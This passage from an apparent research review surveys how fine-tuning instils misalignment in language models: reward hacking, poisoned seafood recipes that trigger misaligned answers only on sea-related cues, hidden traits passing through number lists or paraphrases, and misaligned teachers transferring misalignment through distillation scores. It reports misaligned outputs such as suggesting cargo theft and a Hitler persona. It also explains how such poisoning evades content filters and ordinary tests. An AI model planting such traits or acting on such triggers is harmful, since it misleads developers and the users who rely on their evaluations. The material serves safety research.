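Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which the text carries a hidden trace of the model and prompt that produced it. Such traces pass most easily between closely related models, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same answers from GPT-4o-mini. After training without the instruction, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked a lot, hacked less. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. This suggests the readable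 reasoning is at least part of the cause. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, so a hidden trace may have added to it.

The fall in GPT-4.1's hacking makes sense if the data taught models to think about hacking and then not to do it. The first lesson would be newer to a model that rarely considered hacking, while a model that already hacked often would have more to learn from the honest endings.

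The choice of examples could also have contributed. Some problems may be hard to hack, so the model talks about cheating but has no good way to do it. If the filter mostly kept such problems, the training data would contain an unusual amount of talk about hacking. Sampling ten answers to each problem reduces this risk, because even an easily hacked problem will usually get at least one honest answer, but it doesn't remove the risk entirely.

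A direct test would be to delete the reasoning and train only on the honest code. If hacking still increased, the written reasoning could not be the cause. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable, but they don't report one. They also found the effect only in this kind of programming problem and in a multiple-choice version of it.

Turner sees the result as support for the argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* that training strengthens the computations behind an answer as well as the answer. The experiment shows only that training on a line of reasoning makes that reasoning more common. A gradient step raises the probability of the target text through whatever change to the weights does so most easily, which may not strengthen the computation that first produced the text. The experiment also used SFT on 146 examples, so it is only indirect evidence about RL.

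### Poisoned seafood

Inoculation and innocent explanations can keep a model well behaved on the standard questions, but those questions may not show everything it has learned. Dubiński, Evans and colleagues demonstrated this with a set of recipes. Most were ordinary recipes without fish, but every recipe for fish or seafood contained something poisonous, and the assistant never mentioned the danger. The recipe for baked cod, for instance, called for a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves.

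GPT-4o was trained on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisoned, then asked the standard questions in two versions. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. In the other versions, its answers were misaligned 4.3% of the time when the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 1.4% when the question was about a seafood dinner party. These three questions were selected from eight. Evans told Qureshi that the model would suggest freelancing to someone who wanted money quickly, but would suggest stealing cargo from ships if the question mentioned the maritime industry.

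So a narrow cue triggered broader bad behaviour, since stealing cargo has nothing to do with poisoning a meal. The researchers call this conditional misalignment. The model's accuracy on a truthfulness test was also unchanged, so this ordinary check would not have revealed the problem either. The problem was easier to see in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even with 10% poisoned recipes.

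The result fits the earlier argument about characters. The good recipes are evidence against a character who is malicious everywhere, but not against one who is malicious only on topics involving the sea, because the data contained no safe seafood recipes. It would be useful to know how much safe seafood data it takes to remove the effect.

### What the remedies leave behind

The same researchers tested other common remedies. The table shows the share of misaligned answers on the standard questions, first in their usual form and then with a cue from the training data.

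| Training | Model | Usual questions | With a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversation | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good conversation | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.3% |

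The cue in the first three rows was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. In the last two, the user said that the answer was for a class and would not intentionally contain errors, so the prompt can hardly have been a request for bad advice. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same prompt.

Diluting the insecure code hid a large misalignment effect, whereas training on good conversation afterwards removed nearly all of the misalignment, even when the cue was present. The remaining rate of 0.41% would still matter in a product with millions of users, but it is weak evidence that corrective training only hides the problem. The request for teaching material worked much better in GPT-4o than in GPT-4.1, and nobody has explained why.

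Corrective training may leave more misalignment behind in realistic settings. Dubiński and colleagues report that when Anthropic gave its reward-hacking model further safety training on chat prompts, misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model used tools.

After inoculation, it can be hard to predict which prompts will trigger the trained behaviour. The researchers reused the 90 harmless answers that fit Hitler, marking them with an unusual formatting request and mixing them with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of its answers when a prompt used this format. They then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven gave Hitler's name in 1% of answers or fewer when no instruction was present. The rate was close to 100% when the training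 instruction was restored. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also raised the rate substantially.

Some of this may have little to do with inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to as much as 90% in some of the inoculated models, but it also raised it from 31% to 69% in models that were never inoculated. A different instruction, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century, completely suppressed the Hitler persona, and only close paraphrases of that instruction brought it back.

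The researchers also investigated why inoculation had worked better in Anthropic's RL than in their own SFT. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the training answers, 21.6% of GPT-4.1's responses to the standard questions were misaligned if the instruction was repeated. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, as a model does in RL, the rate was 11.6%, and similar but harmless instructions had no effect. Including written reasoning in the training data also seemed to help. In DeepSeek-V3.1, it lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. With the reasoning deleted from the answers, the rate was still only 6.3%, so the reasoning itself explains only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1%. None of these experiments used RL, and conditional misalignment under full RL remains largely untested.

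A rare cue is also very hard to find by ordinary testing. Suppose one real prompt in a thousand mentions the sea, and a model like the one trained on the recipes gives a misaligned answer to 5% of those prompts. Its overall rate of misaligned answers is then one in 20,000. The standard evaluation collects 800 answers. If its questions were a random sample of real prompts, there would be about a 4% chance that even one of those answers was misaligned. A million real conversations would contain about 50 misaligned answers.

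Dubiński and colleagues suggest much broader tests, or tools that use the structure of the training data to look for unwanted behaviour. Such tools could greatly narrow the search, because nearly all the cues in these experiments resembled something in the training prompts. But the developer would still need to guess which of many thousands of prompts might matter. Someone who didn't know that the seafood recipes were poisoned would have little reason to ask about fishing trips.

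## How can a trait pass through outputs that show no trace of it?

In the experiments described so far, a reader who knew what to look for could have found a clue in the training data, such as the oleander leaves in the poisoned recipes or the remarks about passing the tests that accompany the honest programming solutions. In subliminal learning, the student model picks up the trait even though its training data contain no such clue.

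Alex Cloud, Minh Le, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. In the best-known experiment, the teacher is a chat model with a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. The prompt is to love owls and think about them all the time. The researchers give the teacher a few numbers, ask it to continue the list, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. Then they use SFT to train the student, a fresh copy of the same model without the owl instruction, on the remaining lists.

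When the researchers asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, report that the gain was 48 percentage points and that traits also passed through code and written-out mathematical reasoning. The change can go beyond a one-word answer. For example, a student whose teacher loved cats might reply, "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

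Misalignment passed in the same way. According to Gisler and colleagues, the researchers fine-tuned a teacher until it was broadly misaligned, then had it write lists of numbers. They removed numbers with negative associations, but a student trained on the remaining numbers still became misaligned. A Live Science report on the study, Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, takes its headline from a violent, misaligned answer. So the broad misalignment described in earlier sections can pass from one model to another through data that looks harmless.

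The effect depends heavily on the two models having the same origin. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) note in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* that a student with a different base model does not learn the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites one exception, in which a trait passed between different models when the training questions covered a broad range of subjects. But Gisler and colleagues point out that the text in that study kept some association with the trait even after filtering, so the student may have learned the trait partly from the content in the ordinary way.

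This dependence is the best clue to the mechanism. If the numbers contained a coded message about owls, any sufficiently capable model should be able to learn from it.

### What one small step has to do

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, one sufficiently small gradient step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher in weight space, whatever the inputs. The derivation is short if the student copies the teacher's numerical outputs and the loss is squared error.

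Let both models start from the weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0+\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the outputs on input $x$, and $J(x)$ for the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by

$$d(x) = f_{\theta_0+\Delta}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x) \approx J(x)\,\Delta.$$

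The student minimises $L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta_0+\Delta}(x)\rVert^2$. Its first gradient step, of size $\eta$, changes its weights by

$$s = -\eta\,\nabla L(\theta_0) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top} d(x)\big].$$

Taking the inner product of this step with the teacher's own change gives

$$\Delta\cdot s = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(J(x)\Delta)\cdot d(x)\big] \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert d(x)\rVert^2 \;\ge\; 0.$$

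A squared norm cannot be negative, so to this order of approximation the student never steps against the direction in which the teacher moved. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't affect its outputs on the training inputs. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs are about.

To get from weights to a trait, suppose the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step on a loss $L_{\text{trait}}$, so that $\Delta=-\varepsilon\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$. The student's step then changes that loss by about

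$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)\cdot s = -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\Delta\cdot s \;\le\; 0.$$

Copying the teacher on unrelated inputs therefore either moves the student towards the trait or leaves the trait where it was.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this can happen. The model's score for some number is $a+b$, and its score for owls is $b$. The teacher and student both start with the two weights at zero. Training the teacher to raise its owl score increases $b$ by 0.1, which also raises its number score by 0.1. The student then trains only on the teacher's number score. That score depends equally on both weights, so a step of size 0.5 raises each by 0.05. The student's number score now matches the teacher's, and its owl score has risen half as much as the teacher's.

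Now suppose the student is a different model, in which the number score is still $a+b$ but the owl score is $a-b$. The same step makes the number scores match but leaves the owl score at zero. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about real networks. The link between a preference and a shift in the numbers happens to hold for particular weights, so only a student whose weights share that link can acquire the preference from the numbers.

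Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect without language, in an experiment described in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026). The teacher is a small network with the usual outputs for classifying images of handwritten digits and some extra outputs with no task. Training it on digits changes the extra outputs too, because they depend on the same inner layers. A student with the same starting weights then trains on random noise to copy only the teacher's extra outputs. This training includes no images of digits and no labels, yet the student picks up some of the teacher's ability to classify digits.

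### What the theorem does not cover

The derivation covers a single step from the shared starting point. The matrix $J(x)$ changes as the student's weights change, so later steps could go in a different direction. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the proof as local, with no guarantee for a whole training run. It also argues that a teacher further from the starting point gives a clearer signal at first, but that long training may recover a smaller fraction of the teacher's change. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) followed the digit experiment step by step in 100 runs and concluded that the alignment persists and causes the transfer. This evidence is useful, but it comes from a digit classifier, which is very different from a language model.

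The theorem gives the sign of the inner product but not its size, so a student could move towards the teacher by an amount too small to change any answer. Egan and colleagues infer that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry that trait, but this is too strong as a claim about behaviour, and several failed transfers below contradict it.

Ordinary SFT also uses sampled tokens instead of the teacher's exact scores, but this turns out to matter less than one might expect. Averaged over the teacher's samples, the push on each token's score is the teacher's probability for it minus the student's. The inner product then becomes

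$$\Delta\cdot s \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{t}\,\delta_t(x)\big],$$

where $\delta_t(x)$ is the change that $\Delta$ makes to the score of token $t$, and the variance is over tokens drawn with the student's own probabilities. A variance cannot be negative either. With a finite sample the average is noisy, and the filter removes some of the teacher's replies, so the guarantee is only approximate.

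A more serious gap is that the owl teacher has the same weights as the student and differs only in its prompt. In the theorem's notation $\Delta$ is zero, so strictly the theorem doesn't apply to the best-known experiment. Closing this gap would require showing that a prompt can act like a change of weights.

### Where the signal sits in the numbers

Zur and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some tokens are entangled. A language model has many more tokens than it has dimensions in its last layer, so it cannot set every token's score independently. If $h$ is the last activation vector and $u_t$ is the direction for token $t$, the token's score is $u_t\cdot h$. Moving $h$ towards the direction for "owl" also raises the score of every number whose direction happens to lie close to it. Amjith and colleagues give the example of "087", which becomes more likely along with "owl". Conversely, a prompt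 containing "087" can make the model favour owls.

Entangled tokens cannot be the main carrier, although they would explain both the hidden signal and the need for a shared base model. Schrodi and colleagues removed them from the training data, and students still learned the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the effect, even though it leaves the count of every number unchanged. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell a trait-carrying teacher's lists from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. So the preference does not seem to appear simply as a surplus of certain numbers.

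Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to what they call divergence tokens. At most positions in a list written by an owl-loving teacher, a cat-loving teacher given the same text so far would write the same next token. Divergence tokens are the few places where it would write a different one. When the researchers masked those positions, so that the student got no training signal from them, most of the transfer disappeared. The derivation above suggests why. Where the teacher's probabilities hardly differ from the student's, $d(x)$ is close to zero and the student has almost nothing to learn.

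Divergence tokens show where in the data the signal is, but they don't explain why training a model to predict a different digit should make it prefer owls.

### A direction that the student copies

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on steering, the technique OpenAI's researchers used to test the toxic persona feature. Blank and colleagues measured two steering vectors, mostly in Qwen2.5-7B:

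$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(\text{trait prompt},x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(\text{neutral prompt},x) - h_0(\text{neutral prompt},x)\big]$$

Here $h_0$ is the original model's activation and $h_{\text{student}}$ is the trained student's. The first vector is the average effect of the instruction about owls or cats, and the second is the average effect of training on the numbers. Their directions became more similar during training. In a student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the similarity stayed at about 0.1.

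A similarity could be a side effect, so the researchers also intervened on both the teacher and the student. They kept the trait prompt but removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the teacher's activations while it wrote its numbers, and students trained on these numbers hardly acquired the trait. When they dropped the prompt and added the vector instead, students did acquire it. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the untrained model made it express the trait, and undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the trait.

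This closes much of the gap in the theorem, because adding a constant vector to a layer's activations has the same effect as changing a constant term in the layer's weights. A prompted teacher is then roughly a model with slightly different weights, and the vector takes the place of $\Delta$.

It also suggests how numbers can carry a preference for owls. Some of the vector's effects are ones a person can recognise, such as making the word "owl" more likely. Others depend on arbitrary details of one network, such as making one digit slightly more likely than another after a particular list. The filter removes only the recognisable effects. Learning the vector still helps the student predict the remaining numbers, and the student then acquires the recognisable effects too.

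Blank and colleagues tested two consequences of the idea that the student copies a vector. The first is that a trait should pass only if its vector works when researchers add it to the model directly. Across 16 animals, how often the trait passed and how often its vector worked when added directly had a correlation of 0.75, and the traits for the four animals whose vectors had no effect (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) did not pass. Students also learned random vectors from steered teachers, but acquired no recognisable trait. The second is that a vector from one model should be of little help in predicting another model's numbers. Steering OLMo with its own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written when given the same trait.

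The account is incomplete, as its authors say. In Qwen, the vector recovers only part of the cat preference that training produces, and removing the vector leaves some of that preference. Training for ten epochs instead of two also gave weaker results, which the account does not explain.

Amjith and colleagues found similar vectors in Qwen3-VL-8B, which processes both text and images. They trained students on 100,000 lists of numbers, then used each student as the part of an image generator that processes the prompt. When the student's teacher preferred cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. In one comparison, taking only the constant part of the change that training produced and adding it to the untrained model raised the share of cats by 7.2 points, while the actual students raised it by 5.3. So a preference learned from numbers can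 affect images, and a single constant shift can account for the effect.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared the token and vector accounts on the same data. For families of 30 traits, such as colours or animals, they measured how much each teacher's data raised the probability of each possible answer, then tried to predict the results. Predictions made by steering the untrained model with the teacher's vector had correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 with the measured results in twelve settings. The two measures based on entangled tokens had correlations of −0.13 to 0.44.

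Their tables also show that the student often learns something vaguer than the teacher's trait. When the teacher favored emerald, the student's probability of answering "green" rose more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own, and in 56.4% an answer from the same group did. The toy model shows a small version of this, since the student also changed the weight $a$, which had stayed the same in the teacher.

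Students seem to pick up the subject of a teacher's preference more reliably than the teacher's attitude towards it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher that *hated* cats, and these students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three students of the cat-hating teacher almost never named a cat, while the third did so 60% of the time. Attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which was the favourite in 65% of answers from students of a teacher that loved it and 3% from students of one that hated it.

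### Random numbers and no teacher

Long and Paulo got a similar effect without a teacher model in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (November 2026). They took nearly 20,000 prompts that ask for more numbers and filled in the replies with a random number generator.

Training a model on all of the numbers left its favourite animals roughly unchanged. Long and Paulo then used this model to score each number by how much training on it should push the model towards naming elephants instead of other animals. The score is a product of two gradients, like the product in the first section that measures how far a step on one output changes another. Finally, they trained the original model on the same lists, but masked the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants.

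Llama-3.2-1B had named the elephant 17% of the time before training. After training on the masked lists, it did so 80% of the time. Cats rose from 2% to 54% in the same way, and wolves from 4% to 45%. Some rarely chosen animals, such as snakes and orangutans, reached only 6% to 8%. Masking the numbers that favoured elephants had the opposite effect and drove the rate to almost zero, whereas masking numbers at random changed very little. (The figures are averages over five runs.)

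The simplest interpretation is that training on any number happens to shift the model slightly toward or away from each animal. In a random list, these shifts cancel out. Removing the numbers that shift the model away from elephants lets the remaining shifts add up, so all the information about elephants comes from the choice of which numbers to train on. A teacher model that prefers elephants may have a similar effect by producing numbers that shift the student toward elephants slightly more often than chance. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

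The result is also relevant to the dispute about special tokens. Long and Paulo divided the numbers into ten equal groups by score and masked one group at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% to 50% across the groups, so the effect does not depend on a handful of unusual numbers. A teacher's influence may be concentrated in divergence tokens, but a trait can also be spread thinly over ordinary tokens.

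The scores had to come from a model that had already trained on the random numbers. With scores from the original model, masking raised the elephant rate only to between 25% and 28%. The one-step theorem has the same weakness, because gradients at the starting point are a poor guide to the rest of the run. The best numbers to mask also differed between models, and even between runs that differed only in random seed and data order. Someone planting a trait this way might therefore need to know a lot about the training run in advance. Long and Paulo call their note preliminary and say they are unsure why the method works.

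### Does it need LoRA and the right prompt?

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the number experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B while varying the rank of the LoRA addition, which limits how many independent directions training can use in each weight matrix. When a preference passed at all, it usually passed best at a middle rank, such as 8 for cats, and more weakly at lower and higher ranks. When they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

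The effect also depended on the system prompt. The table shows the share of answers that named a wolf after the student trained with Qwen's default prompt, which states the model's name and maker. Before this training, the model named a wolf 8.9% of the time.

| LoRA rank | Same prompt in the test | No system prompt | Prompt naming ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
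| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |

The last two columns hardly change with rank. They probably reflect the model's baseline preference for wolves under those prompts. If so, almost no preference transferred unless the prompts matched.

Nief and colleagues traced this to particular words. They switched the LoRA addition on only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its prompt, and most of the preference for cats or eagles returned. Switching it on everywhere else had little effect. When both training and testing used a prompt that named Claude instead, the wolf rate reached 75.8%, but the cat rate never rose above 3%.

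Low rank could matter because it lets training change the model in only a few directions. Adding one constant vector, like the owl vector, may then be the easiest way to fit slightly unusual numbers, whereas a model with all its weights free to change can fit the digit patterns more directly. Consistent with this, Nief and colleagues found that the largest single component of the LoRA addition was enough to recover most of the effect at ranks below 64.

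Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences in Qwen, Llama or OLMo under full fine-tuning. But other evidence suggests that the effect is not just an artifact of LoRA. In Amjith and colleagues' experiments, LoRA training at rank 8 multiplied the probability of the teacher's trait by a geometric mean of about 48, and training at rank 256 still multiplied it by about 31. In fully fine-tuned cat students, the share of cats in generated pictures rose by 21.4 percentage points, more than in the LoRA students on the same prompt.

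These results don't directly contradict each other. Amjith and colleagues used a newer model and ten times as many lists, and they measured probabilities and pictures, whereas Nief and colleagues counted sampled answers. The result for full fine-tuning comes from only two students and one prompt. Ten times as much data might make a weak effect visible. The digit-classifying network also shows that the basic mechanism doesn't require LoRA. I think a low rank makes the effect much stronger in models of this size, but nobody has yet shown that it is necessary.

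Findings conflict more directly on the choice of optimizer. Plain stochastic gradient descent uses one learning rate for every weight, whereas Adam, the usual choice for language models, scales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients. Blank and colleagues got no transfer with plain gradient descent. They found that a few LoRA weights with very large gradients outweighed the part of the updates along the teacher's vector. But Nief and colleagues report about as much transfer with plain gradient descent as with an Adam-type optimizer. Blank and colleagues mention a concurrent result of this kind and say they could not replicate it.

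The effect's dependence on prompts makes it less likely in any given case, but it also makes a negative test result less informative. A developer who trains a model with one system prompt and releases it with the same prompt unintentionally creates the matching condition. A tester who leaves the prompt out could miss the preference completely, as ordinary tests missed the conditional misalignment in the last section.

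### How widely the effect reproduces

Van der Weijden and colleagues published the most systematic reproduction in September 2026. They compared each student with a control trained on numbers from an ordinary copy of the model. Preferences passed clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, less so in Gemma 3 4B, and hardly at all in Ministral 8B.

They also tried preferences for actors and politicians. Preferences for politicians passed more strongly than preferences for animals, and in one case the share of Qwen's answers naming Donald Trump rose from about 0.06% to about 78%. Qwen also became less likely to refuse to name a politician. When the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers, preferences still passed, but generally more weakly. The filter checked only the notation, so many of the moves may have been illegal. Lists of one-digit numbers worked better than lists of three-digit numbers, which surprised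 the researchers because shorter numbers leave less room for a hidden signal.

Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from a teacher that loved that animal. Under the theorem, a single training step cannot move the student against the teacher's change, so either this does not hold over a full training run or related animals gained at the expense of the teacher's favorite, as in Zhao and Zhong's tables. Training on numbers from animal-loving teachers also disrupted Qwen's answers more generally, and the share that just named an animal, as asked, fell from about 99% to about 50%.

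The result for Ministral is the best evidence that some models resist the effect, but it comes from a single LoRA rank, 8. Nief and colleagues' wolf preference was more than twice as strong at rank 32 as at rank 8, so a different rank might have changed the result. Findings also conflict for Llama 3.1 8B, in which Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer, but Blank and colleagues report that preferences transferred with LoRA and Adam.

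Other studies show that more kinds of data can carry a trait. In October 2026, Egan and colleagues showed that animal preferences transfer on seven new tasks, which they used in work on a method of searching for unknown traits in a student's weight changes. Zhao and Zhong found the same clusters of related traits using chemical symbols, randomly chosen tokens, mathematical solutions and Python code.

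Gisler and colleagues used training data closest to ordinary text. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt to love a certain animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences about other things, such as how microscopes magnify small objects. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those with nearly perfect scores. They trained a student model on these paraphrases and a control student on paraphrases by a teacher with no system prompt, so the two sets of training sentences had the same meanings in different words. When the teacher was prompted to love dolphins, its student chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the control did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and only two or three points each for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was not statistically significant.

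The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults, such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points over the control. The mere mention of dolphins doesn't explain the rise, because insults paraphrased by the neutral teacher caused no significant change. Softened insults probably don't explain it either, since a second check found softening in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases. But no people checked the paraphrases systematically, so both models could have missed some difference in tone.

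This experiment is harder to dismiss as a curiosity about digits, because developers routinely have models rewrite text for training. It also shows how little a filter for content can do when the signal lies in the choice among equally faithful wordings. (Whether a trait can pass when the student writes everything itself and the other model only scores it is a separate question.)

Nearly all of this follow-up work concerns simple preferences, such as favourite animals and colours. The transfer of misalignment matters much more for safety but has received less independent testing. Bozoukov and colleagues reported in December 2025 that misalignment can pass through paraphrases. But the original study got its most reliable results from OpenAI's models, and van der Weijden and colleagues say the fine-tuning service it used is no longer available. Other researchers can therefore test the strongest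 claims only on different models, where even a preference for owls transfers unreliably.

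## Can a trait pass when the student writes everything and another model only grades it?

In the experiments with owls and numbers, the student imitated text that a teacher had written. A grader only scores text that the student wrote, so any trait that passes from the grader to the student must pass through the scores.

How much information the grades can carry depends on the training method. In on-policy distillation, the teacher returns a number for every token. In GRPO, a judge usually returns one number for a whole answer. A preference label records only which of two answers the grader preferred.

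### A number for every token

Askin and colleagues tested on-policy distillation with teachers they had made misaligned, each by training it on the bad answers from one of their twelve combinations of topic and task. The student was a copy of the original, well-behaved model. It wrote up to five answers to each of 240 ordinary prompts on 29 topics, and training then minimised

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_i \big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})-\log\pi_T(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\big)\Big],$$

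where $\pi_T$ is the teacher's probability. In practice, each token gets a weight of roughly $\log\pi_T-\log\pi_\theta$. Suppose the student advises someone to see a doctor, and gives the word "doctor" a probability of 0.6 where the teacher gives it 0.2. The weight is then $\ln(0.2/0.6)\approx-1.1$, so training makes the word less likely. A word to which the student gives 0.02 and the teacher 0.2 gets a weight of about $+2.3$. (These probabilities are invented.)

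The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers for the teachers and for students trained in three ways.

| Model and test | Teacher | SFT on the teacher's text | On-policy distillation | Off-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, four combinations | 83.3 | 57.6 | 67.2 | 71.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all twelve | 52.1 | 29.8 | 41.2 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, all twelve | 49.8 | 27.1 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
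| OLMo 3 7B, all twelve | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.5 | 36.0 |

The first row covers only advice and critique in medicine and sports, where the original Llama model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. On-policy distillation closed about 79% of the gap between that rate and the teacher's, compared with 66% for SFT. The rates are lower when all twelve combinations are included, partly because summaries give fewer opportunities for harmful content.

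So the students learned more from a teacher's scores on their own text than from imitating the teacher's text. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because the scores apply to answers the students are likely to give. The teacher also keeps scoring the new answers that the students write as they change.

The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that the student occasionally writes a bad answer and the teacher's scores make such answers more common. They had Gemini-2.5-Flash check each answer before the update and discard the bad ones, which removed 15% to 20% of the samples. The filter made almost no difference. After three passes through the data, the rate was 39.6% with the filter and 39.3% without it for Llama, 37.6% and 36.8% for Qwen, and 33.8% and 34.4% for OLMo.

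The weights show why a filter of this kind would fail. The answer that recommends a doctor is good and passes the filter, but the teacher's score still pushes against the word "doctor". A developer would find nothing wrong by reading only the answers, but might well notice from the scores that the teacher was penalising sound medical advice. Much of the transfer with everyday prompts may therefore be less mysterious than it was with the owls, because the teacher's misalignment can affect its scores through the meaning of the text.

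Mathematics is a cleaner test because a correct derivation contains little harmful content for the teacher to favour. When the prompts were 7,500 mathematics problems, on-policy distillation raised Llama's rate only to 24.5%, even though the student wrote more than six times as many answers as before, and longer ones. That is still well over three times the original rate, although the student trained only on its own solutions to mathematics problems. A teacher trained on good answers would be a useful control, because any teacher that differs from the student might slightly disturb the student's earlier safety training.

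### The teacher sets the direction, the data the amount

Askin and colleagues conclude that the teacher determines where the student becomes misaligned, and that the data determine how much. Ordinary SFT can't separate these influences, because the student learns from the teacher only through text the teacher wrote. In off-policy distillation, the teacher can supply its probabilities for text that another model wrote, so the teacher and the data can be varied separately.

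In one experiment with Qwen3-14B, the researchers trained one model on bad medical tutoring and another on bad sports summaries. Either could write the answers, and either could act as the teacher. The table shows the student's misalignment rate on four kinds of test.

| Teacher | Writer of the answers | Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | Medical advice | Finance tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
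| Medical tutoring | Medical tutoring | 65.2 | 25.8 | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Medical tutoring | Sports summaries | 61.5 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 42.8 |
| Sports summaries | Medical tutoring | 5.0 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 5.8 |
| Sports summaries | Sports summaries | 8.5 | 24.5 | 22.2 | 10.5 |

The results depend almost entirely on the teacher and very little on which model wrote the answers. In another comparison, with a misaligned Qwen teacher, the student's misalignment rate was 62.4% when a Qwen model had written the answers and 58.9% when a Llama model had. Answers from the original, well-behaved model produced about as much misalignment as the teacher's own. On 2,000 mathematics problems, Llama's rate was 28.0% with solutions the teacher wrote and 21.8% even with the dataset's reference solutions. Nobody could find the source of the misalignment by studying those reference solutions, because the teacher had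 no part in writing them.

The derivation in the previous section suggests why this happens. The teacher's history fixes $\Delta$, the change in its weights, before distillation begins. The prompts affect how much of $\Delta$ shows up in the outputs, and a misaligned model and a well-behaved one write much the same thing on mathematics problems. Askin and colleagues explain this in terms of divergence tokens, which are probably rarer in mathematics.

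The rule is only approximate. When the teacher was trained on finance tutoring, the student wrote misaligned sports summaries 42% of the time if the answers came from a model trained on finance tutoring, and 34% of the time if they came from a model trained on medical tutoring. The researchers tested the claim about direction only with off-policy distillation. It probably holds for on-policy distillation too, but there the student's answers change during training, which could matter.

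The result means that checking the training text gives developers little protection if the teacher is misaligned. An aligned teacher also seems able to undo misalignment, even when the training text is harmful.

### One score for a whole answer

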